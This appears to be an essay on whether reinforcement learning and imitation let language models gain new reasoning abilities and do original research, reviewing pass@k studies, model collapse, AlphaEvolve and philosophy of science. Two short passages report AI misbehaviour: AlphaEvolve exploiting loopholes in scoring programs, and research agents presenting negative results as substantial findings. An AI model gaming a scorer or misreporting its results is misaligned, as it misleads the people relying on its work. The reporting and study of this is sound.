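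In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether training creates ability by giving models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. They reasoned that if it does, a trained model should solve problems that its base model doesn't solve even with many attempts. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after training, in mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts.

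In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In two tests, the trained model also solved almost no problems that its base model had not. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved.

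AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would find the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems whose answers looked easy to guess and read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. The base model had such successes on seven of the hardest problems. Five of these had at least one valid solution, one did not, and one was unclear. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, because a program has to pass many tests.

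A simple calculation shows why such training might only amplify. Many methods reward correct outputs but also penalise the model for moving away from its original probabilities $q(y)$. For a single problem, the best compromise gives each output $y$ a probability proportional to $q(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$, where $r$ is 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the original chance of success was $p$, it becomes

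$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\beta}}{p\,e^{\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

With $\beta = 5$, a success rate of 1% rises to 60%, but a rate of one in a million rises only to about 0.015%, and zero remains zero. The formula treats each problem separately, but a real network uses the same weights for every problem, so practice on one can change its answers to another. Any really new ability has to come from this effect of practice on other problems.

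Yue and colleagues' results vary more than their conclusion suggests. On MATH500, an easier set of 500 problems, all six trained models, each trained with a different algorithm, slightly outperformed the base model at 256 attempts per problem, solving 96.4% to 97.4% of the problems, compared with 96.2%. Three of the six were also marginally ahead on the 821 harder problems. The differences are too small to show that training created ability, but they suggest that training does not inevitably reduce coverage, at least early on.

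The same study found that distillation, in which a model learns by imitating a stronger one, raised the student's success rate for any number of attempts. Imitation therefore expanded what the student could do, while learning from a judge mostly did not. This is the opposite of the usual view that models gain new abilities through reinforcement learning and only copy existing ones through imitation. However, the stronger model had learned partly from a judge.

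### Longer training

Researchers at the chip company Nvidia argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. Their paper "ProRL" (2025) describes more than 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on about 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles and science as well as mathematics and programming. They periodically replaced the reference model used in the penalty, so that the new model would not be kept close to the original. They reported that the resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model solved some problems on which the starting model had failed at every attempt.

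In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), some of whom had worked on ProRL, gave ProRL's released models far more attempts per problem, from 1,024 to 16,384 in most tests. The second version of the trained model and its starting model both solved the same 2,388 problems at least once. The trained model solved another 48 that the starting model had not, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved.

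The results varied by type of problem. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the trained model was right 96% of the time and the starting model 12%, but with 2,048 attempts both solved every problem. Researchers who allowed only a few attempts might have mistaken this gap for a new ability. On a task that involved counting animals' legs, the trained model solved 28% of problems with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model solved 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other kinds of puzzle, the trained model stayed ahead however many attempts the researchers sampled, which is better evidence of a new ability.

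A language model gives every possible output a probability above zero, so strictly speaking, no output is impossible for it. Wu and colleagues therefore define what a model can do relative to a number of attempts. Raising an answer's probability from one in a trillion to one in two would formally count as amplification, but in practice nobody could have obtained that answer from the base model. ProRL's starting model had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model trained by reinforcement learning, so the "base" in this comparison was not purely an imitator of people and had already been influenced by a judge.

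It is still unclear whether longer training helps. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training narrows what a model can do and that prolonged training can widen it. Wu and colleagues saw roughly the reverse on two sets of mathematics problems, where coverage rose partway through training but ended lower than it started.

### Combining learned skills

A model may almost never solve a problem that takes many steps, even when every step is familiar. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls this the multiplicative barrier. Suppose that a problem takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will get all 50 right about once in 70,000 attempts, so the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is only 0.4%. If training on shorter problems raised the accuracy of each step to 98%, the model would solve the long problem on 36%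 of its first attempts, and almost always within 256. Training can therefore give a model a new ability just by making its existing skills more reliable.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using invented operations on strings of text. They taught a model what each operation did, then hid the definitions and rewarded it for correctly predicting the result of applying one operation after another. The model learned to handle pairs it had not practised and chains longer than any in its training. It also became better at combining operations in a different task, if it already knew that task's operations. Further imitation of correct solutions did not have these effects. Yuan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can teach new skills made from old ones. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found a similar effect in *How Does RL Post-training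 Induce Skill Composition?*, which used Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Their models solved larger puzzles than they had trained on and used arrangements of operations they had not seen, although some arrangements remained difficult.

Other experiments did not find such transfer. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills raised accuracy on each, often to above 69%, but in almost every case the models still failed at problems that needed two skills together. On problems that needed a different kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero.

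The choice of training problems probably explains much of the disagreement. Yuan's model practised combining skills, while the models in *OMEGA* practised them one at a time. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports an experiment with real mathematics problems, chained so that the answer to one became part of the next. After practice on chains of two, a model with 4 billion parameters got 69.39% of chains of three right, compared with 40.27% after ordinary reinforcement learning. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but practice on separate skills may not be enough for the combined task.

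In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled more tightly what their model could have learned beforehand. They invented an arithmetic with eleven shuffled symbols and used two kinds of problem, one asking for the result of a series of steps and the other for an unknown starting number. They trained some copies of a small model by imitation to work forwards through the steps, some to work backwards and some to do either at random. All three groups got about 80% of short problems right. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the copies that knew both methods reached at least 95%, because they learned which method suited which problem. The copies that knew only one method levelled off at about 60% or 50%, and none of them discovered the other.

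They accept that reinforcement learning helps models chain steps, but they count this as improving an existing strategy rather than learning a new one. This part of the dispute is mostly about what counts as "new". The experiments all show that a model can learn to solve problems it previously could not, using parts it already had.

### Why training can lose solutions

Several 2026 studies examine why a model that becomes more accurate may also solve fewer problems when given many attempts. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that a model usually makes only about eight attempts at each problem during training. If one of the eight succeeds, the model's success rate is probably near 1 in 8, and it would almost certainly solve that problem within 256 attempts. Further training on the problem can't raise pass@256,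 but it can make the model's outputs less varied, so that rare solutions to other problems are lost.

Researchers trained a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters for 20 passes through the same problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, its average first-try accuracy on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its success rate within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When the researchers updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, it solved more of the difficult problems within 256 attempts than the base model did. On the problems used for those updates, the judge had no correct answer to reward, so training could only make the wrong answers less likely, which left more probability for other answers.

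Chen and colleagues also tracked the problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of them early in training, but later stopped solving a larger number of other problems. They take the early gains as evidence that ordinary training creates ability, which the later losses then hide. However, a problem that a model solves once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256, so some of these gains may be old abilities that the first test missed. Their improved training method matched or beat the base model at 256 attempts on all four tests. Its largest gain was on the 2025 AIME, from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30.

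*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses occur on problems the base model rarely solves. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, eight attempts will all fail 92% of the time. Training may then commit the model to another approach before it has produced a correct solution for the judge to reward.

Coverage doesn't always fall. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a model with 1 billion parameters through 13 stages of training. Its first-try accuracy on school arithmetic problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its coverage, the share it solved within 256 attempts, rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They also trained simple programs to detect reasoning mistakes from the model's internal states, and these did about equally well at every stage. They conclude that training helped the model use reasoning it already had. That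 is reasonable for the 94.5% of problems it could already solve, but since coverage rose, the model may also have learned something new.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identified problems at the edge of a model's ability, gave the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then used reinforcement learning to consolidate what it had learned. The model got new approaches from imitating the teacher, and training with the judge made them reliable. Success rates rose in three model families, both with one attempt per problem and with 256.

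These experiments suggest that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more reliable, but can also combine familiar steps into new solutions. They provide little evidence that it produces unfamiliar strategies from scratch. However, the experiments used models with at most about 32 billion parameters. Commercial developers train much larger models for longer, so their results may differ.

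### Training on unjudged output

A model that trains on its own outputs has no source of improvement if nothing scores them. If it is right 40% of the time, an exact imitator of it will be too. But if a judge first removes nine-tenths of the wrong answers, correct ones make up 0.4/(0.4 + 0.06), or 87%, of what remains, and an exact imitator trained on those answers will be right 87% of the time.

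Copying without a judge also loses variety when the sample is limited. An answer that makes up 1% of the outputs has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100. If it doesn't appear, a model that imitates the sample exactly will never produce it, and neither will any model that learns from that one. Rare good answers are as likely to be lost as equally rare bad ones.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed this in "AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data" (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on the previous one's output. The later models became worse at predicting real text, and their own text became repetitive. By the ninth generation, one prompt about church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When the researchers kept 10% of the original articles in each generation's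 training data, the damage was much smaller.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected in "Is Model Collapse Inevitable?" (2024) that developers don't usually throw away old data. In a simple mathematical model, they showed that the error grows without limit if each generation's output replaces the previous data, but stays bounded if the output is added to it. Keeping the human text therefore prevents collapse, but it doesn't improve the model. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues found in "Beyond Model Collapse" (2024) that selecting among the generated examples could improve it, even when the selector made some mistakes. AlphaGo Zero improved by training only on its own games, because the rules of Go determined who won each one.

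### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, adds a judge to a language model without retraining it. A user supplies a program to improve and a second program that scores it. Google's Gemini reads some of the better attempts so far and proposes changes to the code. AlphaEvolve runs the new versions, stores their scores and uses the most promising versions in the next prompt. It also keeps some variety among them so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

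One of AlphaEvolve's results was a procedure for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are grids of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 49. AlphaEvolve's procedure takes 48 and works for complex numbers. A computer can check every entry of the result, so nobody had to trust that the language model was right.

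DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems and reported that it matched the best known result in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. The system also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average. Both the language model and the judged evolutionary search contributed to AlphaEvolve's performance. When the developers removed the search, so that the model always started from the original program, the results were significantly worse. They were also worse when only a small language model proposed the changes.

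The method requires a score that a computer can calculate, which rules out most questions in history and many in medicine. The score also has to measure exactly what the user wants. In "Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale" (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that it was good at exploiting loopholes in a scoring program. They had to write the scoring programs carefully to get valid mathematical results.

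### What imitation contributes

Yudkowsky and Soares cite AlphaGo in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* as direct evidence that students can exceed their masters. AlphaGo does show that a system can start from human games and become better than any human. But it is poor evidence about imitation alone, because the version trained only to imitate human moves lost more than four in five games to the version that had also learned from winning and losing.

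Researchers can measure what imitation contributes by training systems without it. In Go, AlphaGo Zero learned without imitation and eventually became the strongest of the AlphaGo systems, though the comparison with AlphaGo Master isn't perfectly controlled, because Master also used features of the game that people had designed. In StarCraft, removing human data made the system much weaker. A language model that started without imitation would almost never produce anything the judge could reward. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ passages of 20 tokens, and a random one will practically never be a proof or a working program.

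Yue and colleagues attribute the difference between Go and language to the number of possible outputs and to a language model's prior knowledge. Scoring must matter too. Even when both players in a game of Go move at random, one of them wins, so the judge has something to reward from the start. But if a proof checker rejects every attempt, the model gets no signal about how to improve. As Patel argued against Sutton, imitation provides the first successes for a judge to build on. After that, how much imitation contributes to the result depends on how far the judge moves the system from its starting point.

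For a particular output, the imitator's original probability gives a rough measure of this. The graph-colouring model already succeeded 12% of the time before ProRL's training, so it had most of the ability already. Move 37 is at the other extreme. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose it, and a random choice among the roughly 325 empty points would have been about 30 times more likely to find it. Human games helped AlphaGo work out what might follow the move, but to choose it, the search had to overcome what the program had learned from people.

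## The scientific method as a recipe learned from examples

AlphaGo's search could find moves that people would hardly ever play, but its designers had to write the search into the program. Scientists also have methods for discovering things their teachers didn't know, and they seem to learn these methods mostly from other scientists. If an AI could learn them by imitation too, it might make discoveries without anyone designing a search for it.

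### The argument

A cook who has learned to make soup by watching other people can make one from a vegetable that none of them ever used. The method is a copy, but the soup is new. Applied to science, the same reasoning gives this argument:

1. People learn to do research largely from examples.
2. Research is a procedure, and people who follow it gain knowledge that was not in those examples.
3. An imitator can learn a procedure from examples.
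4. Therefore, an imitator can produce knowledge that was not in its examples.

The argument works for simple procedures such as long multiplication, which gives the right answer to anyone who follows the steps. But a scientist can follow the scientific method properly and discover nothing. Long multiplication also needs only pen and paper, whereas a chemist has to mix the chemicals and see what happens. A model that writes the next line of a laboratory notebook only predicts what the chemist would see.

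The conclusion is therefore most plausible for an imitator that can run experiments, or at least calculations, and read the results. Such a system could still have learned everything it does by imitation, because it would check its ideas against those results when people used it, not during training.

### Whether there is a recipe

The English philosopher Francis Bacon claimed to have a recipe for scientific discovery. In *Novum Organum* (1620), he compared his method to a pair of compasses, which lets someone with an unsteady hand draw a perfect circle, and wrote that it "places all wits and understandings nearly on a level". To find out what heat is, he listed things that are hot, such as sunlight and flame, then similar things that are not, such as moonlight, and then things that are hot to different degrees. He then ruled out every property that did not go with heat, including light,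 because moonlight is bright but not warm. He concluded that heat is a kind of motion, which is close to the modern view.

Bacon's lists alone did not give him the answer. After crossing out properties, he allowed himself a provisional guess, which he called the "first vintage". Elimination can also choose only among properties that somebody has thought to list.

Karl Popper denied that such guesses could follow a method. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he wrote that "there is no such thing as a logical method of having new ideas". He thought logic applied afterwards, when scientists deduce predictions from an idea and try to show that they are false. He didn't mind where an idea came from, so his account allows ideas from a language model. But if scientists have no method for having ideas, a model can't learn one from records of their work. Popper also thought that an idea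 becomes part of science only by surviving tests it might have failed. On his account, only this testing can follow a recipe, and a model can't carry it out by predicting what people would write, because it requires observing the world.

Popper may have distinguished too sharply between thinking of ideas and testing them. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon replied in 1973 that a procedure for finding patterns can be much better than blind search even if it doesn't guarantee success. An experienced doctor has no logical method for thinking of diagnoses, but still thinks of better ones than a student.

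Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought that scientists have a method but can't fully put it into words. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he argued that apprentices who watch a master at work pick up rules of the art that the master doesn't consciously know. There is some evidence that research is learned this way. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman studied 92 Nobel laureates who had done their prizewinning work in the United States by 1972, and found that 48 of them had studied or worked under an older laureate. (Good students also seek out good teachers, so apprenticeship may not explain all of this.)

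Polanyi's view partly fits an AI that learns by imitation, since it also learns from examples without anyone stating the rules. But Polanyi's apprentice works alongside the master, while a language model has only what the master wrote. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded using written sources alone, and all those that succeeded had been in touch with people who had already built one.

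Paul Feyerabend went further than Polanyi and argued in *Against Method* (1975) that scientists have no fixed method. His main example was Galileo, who defended the idea that the Earth moves when ordinary observations seemed to refute it. For instance, a stone dropped from a tower lands at its foot, as it would if the Earth stood still. Feyerabend thought that every rule of method had at some time held science back, and that the only principle that never did was "anything goes". An imitator could learn from history that scientists sometimes break rules, but it would have more trouble learning which rule to break next, because the rule-breakers we remember are mostly the ones who succeeded.

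Thomas Kuhn's work is the best support for the recipe analogy. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) and its 1969 postscript, he argued that scientists learn less from rules than from "exemplars", solved problems like those at the end of a textbook chapter. Students work through them until they can see a new problem as similar to an old one. Kuhn thought research advances in the same way. Galileo saw that a ball rolling down one slope and up another behaves like the bob of a pendulum. Christiaan Huygens then analysed a real pendulum as many of Galileo's idealised ones joined together, and Daniel Bernoulli worked out how fast water flows from a hole in a tank by treating the water like Huygens's pendulum. Each got a new result by extending a pattern from solved cases without a rule for doing so, as a good imitator must with an unfamiliar input.

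But Kuhn was describing what he called normal science, in which everybody in a field accepts the same exemplars. In a scientific revolution the exemplars change, and the old ones become a poor guide. Kuhn observed that the people who start revolutions are nearly always very young or very new to their field, and a model trained on the field's entire literature is not new to it.

The premise that research is a procedure therefore holds only in a weaker form. Much of normal science looks like a skill that people learn from examples and apply to new problems, but they still have to test the results, and the skill may not extend to overturning the examples.

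### The BACON programs

Simon set out to show that a computer could follow a procedure for discovery. With Pat Langley, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow, he developed a series of programs called BACON, which they described in *Scientific Discovery* (1987). The programs looked for laws in tables of numbers, using a few simple rules. If two quantities rose together, a program divided one by the other. If one rose as the other fell, it multiplied them. If a combination stayed constant, it reported a law.

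The table uses modern figures to show how these rules lead to Kepler's third law of planetary motion. $D$ is a planet's average distance from the sun, with the Earth's distance as 1, and $P$ is the number of years it takes to orbit once.

| Planet | $D$ | $P$ | $D/P$ | $D^2/P$ | $D^3/P^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
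| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

Distance $D$ and period $P$ rise together, so the program divides $D$ by $P$. The ratio $D/P$ falls as $D$ rises, so it multiplies the two and gets $D^2/P$. This product rises as $D/P$ falls, so it multiplies those two and gets $D^3/P^2$, which is the same for every planet.

In 1992 David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected that people had already done the hard part by choosing what went into the table. Kepler, who had no table with just these two columns, had to decide that distance from the sun was what mattered. In 1596 he had tried to explain the planets' distances by fitting the five regular solids inside one another. Simon had found that some students given only the two columns of numbers could discover the law within about an hour. He took this as evidence that discovery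 is ordinary problem-solving, but it also supports his critics, because it suggests that the hard part was choosing the two columns.

A computer could easily have searched a larger table, since a hundred quantities make only 4,950 pairs. The serious problem is that no table, however large, would include quantities that nobody has thought of measuring.

People still make some of the choices for such systems, though fewer than they used to. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) lists what people supplied to several of them. For Adam, a robot that studied yeast genetics between 2004 and 2009, they provided a logical model of the organism, the laboratory tests, the equipment and the range of hypotheses to consider. For Kosmos, a 2025 system that analyses data in twelve-hour runs, they provided selected data and an objective. Co-Scientist, which ranks biomedical hypotheses, needs only a research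 goal, but people then do the laboratory experiments.

Imitation helps with choosing which quantities to measure. BACON had no information about planets, whereas a language model is trained on text about thousands of quantities that scientists have found worth measuring, and it can suggest some of them. This is a large improvement for normal science, but it helps less when the right quantity is one that no scientist has yet considered.

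### Learning how to learn

Doing research changes how a researcher thinks, whereas doing long multiplication mostly doesn't. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Steven Byrnes argues that today's AI that learns by imitation can't copy this change. His examples of real learning are a program that improves at a game over a million rounds and a 15-year-old who spends 20 years becoming an expert. Both acquire new ways of understanding and build later learning on earlier learning. The game-playing program does this by changing its weights millions of times. A model trained to imitate that program has fixed weights after training, so it would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in the temporary calculations it makes as it reads.

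Byrnes has offered his critics a thought experiment to test the claim. Suppose that AlphaZero, a version of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, trains by self-play until it reaches a rating of 2,500, roughly a grandmaster's. Developers train a transformer to imitate the whole record of this training, from the first random games onwards, and then freeze its weights. Byrnes is confident that the transformer could not continue the improvement until it reached 3,500. A player rated 2,500 would expect to score about 0.3% against one rated 3,500. He agrees that a model can easily copy AlphaZero at any one stage, but he distinguishes this from copying how it improved.

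A critic who thinks that imitation could capture years of human learning accepted that a frozen model would fail, but held that a future imitator could succeed if it played about as many games as AlphaZero and could update itself as it went. Another critic described how a language model might do this. It would write out a position, several possible continuations and its estimate of each, use them to correct its first estimate, and then train on the correction. Byrnes did not particularly object, because this system changes its weights while it plays, and he would no longer call that imitation learning. The disagreement is therefore partly about words, but the critics have accepted that records of improvement are not enough and that the system must also practice.

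The argument about reading is less settled. Byrnes imagines developers training a model on text with all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, removed, then putting several textbooks on the subject in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. He predicts that the model could not build on the subject. Its layers work in a fixed order, and understanding one concept may require understanding several others first, so the model would run out of layers before it reached the harder ideas.

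Critics replied that the model could write notes to itself, which would let its early layers use the conclusions its later layers had reached. Byrnes answered that the notes would be just another textbook, which the model would have to understand from scratch every time it produced a token. The experiments on two-step questions give the critics some support, since models did much better once they had written down the linking name. But the models could already use that name, whereas "eigenvector" would stand for a concept they had yet to learn. Byrnes says that nobody has tried the experiment. The closest existing test may be talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, which wrote a few one-line Python programs after seeing examples. That result is consistent with both views.

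Several commenters thought that Byrnes was blaming imitation for a limit of transformers. He partly agrees, since he accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could copy any learning process. One commenter offered a small counterexample, using code written largely by an AI. It was a recurrent network, which carries a memory forward from step to step, and it learned to imitate a standard rule for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The usual version of this rule picks the machine $i$ with the highest value of

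$$\bar{x}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the machine's average payout so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the player has tried it and $t$ is the total number of tries. The network had trained on runs of 50 choices, but it reportedly went on learning successfully up to the 100th.

An imitator can therefore learn a rule for learning, at least when the rule is this simple. The network only had to keep a count and an average for each machine. AlphaZero adjusts millions of weights, and each adjustment depends on the earlier ones, so an imitator would have to keep track of far more.

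Published claims that transformers have learned to learn are hard to assess. Byrnes points out that someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat a video game opponent, and then does it in two, has learned how to beat that opponent, not how to learn. A better test would train the imitator only on records from before the teacher reached its best, then check whether the imitator goes on to outperform everything in those records. One critic cited a graph as evidence that this had happened, but later conceded that the graph did not show it.

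Byrnes thinks that civilisation learned in much the same way as AlphaZero, because people invented language, mathematics and science "without angels dropping new training data from the heavens". Both did improve through feedback, but AlphaZero keeps what it learns in its weights, whereas people write down much of what they learn. Every generation starts without knowing any physics and gets most of it from books and teachers. Developers could similarly train each new language model on what earlier ones had found. When a commenter cited a recent system that made progress in mathematics in roughly this way, Byrnes replied that it had relied on Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and that people did mathematics for centuries without such a tool. That is a fair point about imitation, but relying on Lean wouldn't prevent such a system from making discoveries.

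Byrnes makes a strong case that a frozen transformer can't reproduce decades of learning, but it is less clear how much research requires such learning. One critic pointed out that many improvements still available in AI research require hardly any new concepts, and the same is probably true of much of what Kuhn called normal science.

### What papers leave out

An imitator can learn a procedure only from examples that show it, and scientific papers mostly show the result. The biologist Peter Medawar asked in 1963 whether the scientific paper was a fraud, because it presents a discovery as an orderly progress from observations to a conclusion. Papers also leave out most failures. Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits followed 221 social-science studies and reported in 2014 that researchers had published strong results about 40 percentage points more often than null ones, and had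 never written up most of the null results.

Selective publication would skew an exact imitator's predictions. Suppose 10 in every 100 ideas work, and researchers publish 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures. For every 100 ideas, the literature then contains nine successes and nine failures. A model trained on it would expect half of all new ideas to work, when the true rate is one in ten.

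Some records do include the failures. Kepler's *Astronomia Nova* (1609) describes at length the theories of Mars's motion he tried and abandoned, including one that was wrong by eight arcminutes. Saved versions of programmers' code show mistakes and repairs, and AI systems can record every step of their reasoning and every experiment they run.

An exact imitator would fail as often as the researchers whose records it learned from. This matters less if the records also show how the researchers noticed that something was wrong and what they did next. The imitator could then fail nine times and succeed on the tenth, as a person would, but perhaps in an afternoon. It would still have to run the experiments, because a record of somebody else's failure can't show whether its own idea works.

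Byrnes doubts that even complete records would be enough. He says that putting the notes of Arthur Cayley, one of the inventors of matrices, in a model's context window would not help it learn linear algebra. His claim is about what a model can learn by reading one set of notes after training. A model trained on the notes of thousands of mathematicians might learn something general about how they recover from false starts. This would be hard to test, because so few mathematicians have kept such notes.

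### Whether AI research ideas are any good

Tests of current systems give some idea of how much of the procedure they have learned. These models were trained with reinforcement learning as well as imitation, so their failures are stronger evidence against pure imitation than their successes are for it.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 natural language processing researchers to write one research idea each. They also built a program on top of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to propose ideas on the same seven topics. It looked up related papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. A language model rewrote all the ideas in the same style, and then 79 experts reviewed them without knowing where they came from. On a ten-point scale, the AI's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the researchers'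 ideas 4.84. The difference was statistically significant in three analyses. The AI's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference was not significant.

The researchers may not have offered their best work. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas, which is close to the middle. The reviewers also agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. When Si and his co-authors split them into two groups and compared which ideas each group ranked highest and lowest, the groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. The program generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, but only about 200 of them were distinct.

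In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the same three authors (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) randomly assigned 43 experts to carry out one idea each, 19 from people and 24 from AI. The experts spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the choice of dataset, but not the main method. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing whether the ideas came from people or AI.

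| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also finished with lower scores, but with only 43 ideas this difference was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas than that the human ideas were better.

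The fall in novelty is odd, because an idea doesn't become less new when somebody carries it out. At least one of the two novelty scores must have been misleading. The fall in effectiveness is easier to understand, because a model that has read mostly about ideas that worked could learn what a promising proposal looks like without learning which proposals are likely to fail.

### Automated scientists

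Other systems attempt the whole process. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, which generates ideas, writes code, runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews it. It can start from code that people supply, or search more widely without any. In 2025 its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, reports that one scored above the acceptance threshold. The developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand.

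Kirgis and colleagues consider peer review a weak test of such systems. NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, has twice sent the same papers to two committees, and about half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted. If each paper had a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted ten would have an 89% chance of getting at least one accepted. Reviewers also have less and less time to catch weak papers. According to *Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch* (2026), submissions to the main part of NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 30,709 in 2026.

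AI reviewers are cheaper than human experts but may be worse at judging research. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) ran four automated systems on the same 15 research proposals and had several AI models score the 60 resulting papers. It concludes that AI reviewers can judge research quality effectively and consistently. But consistent reviewers can still be wrong. When Si and colleagues tested The AI Scientist's reviewing program on their research ideas in 2024, it agreed with the experts' ratings only 43.3% of the time, worse than a coin toss. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that language models' reviews focus on technical soundness and put less emphasis on novelty than experts' reviews do. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) cites an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist that found weak literature reviews and frequent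 failed experiments.

Benchmarks with automatic scoring are more reliable, but they cover only part of the work. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) notes that AstaBench, a collection of 11 tests of scientific work, averages results from separate tasks, so a good overall score doesn't mean that a system has carried a project from start to finish. AI systems can do extremely well when the goal is to improve a single number. Kirgis and colleagues list an experiment in which AI agents reportedly beat the human baseline at speeding up the training of a small language model. In that task, the score determines which results are better, and the people who set the task have already decided what to measure, as they had for BACON.

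To test AI agents on open-ended research, Kirgis and colleagues gave them the questions behind two papers submitted to NeurIPS. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who had spent months on the same questions graded the results. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For each paper, they had six days, $3,000 for model use, extra computing power for experiments and full web access.

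The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The papers scored higher on originality, at 3 and 2 out of 4, and the agents proposed directions close to those the human researchers had taken. They then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, got negative results and presented them as substantial findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They stopped after spending less than half of their budget.

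The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, as instructed. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the faults that the human graders later found. The drafts needed better experiments, but the agents mainly responded by adding caveats to the text. The agents seem to have learned how papers read without learning how researchers rescue a failing project.

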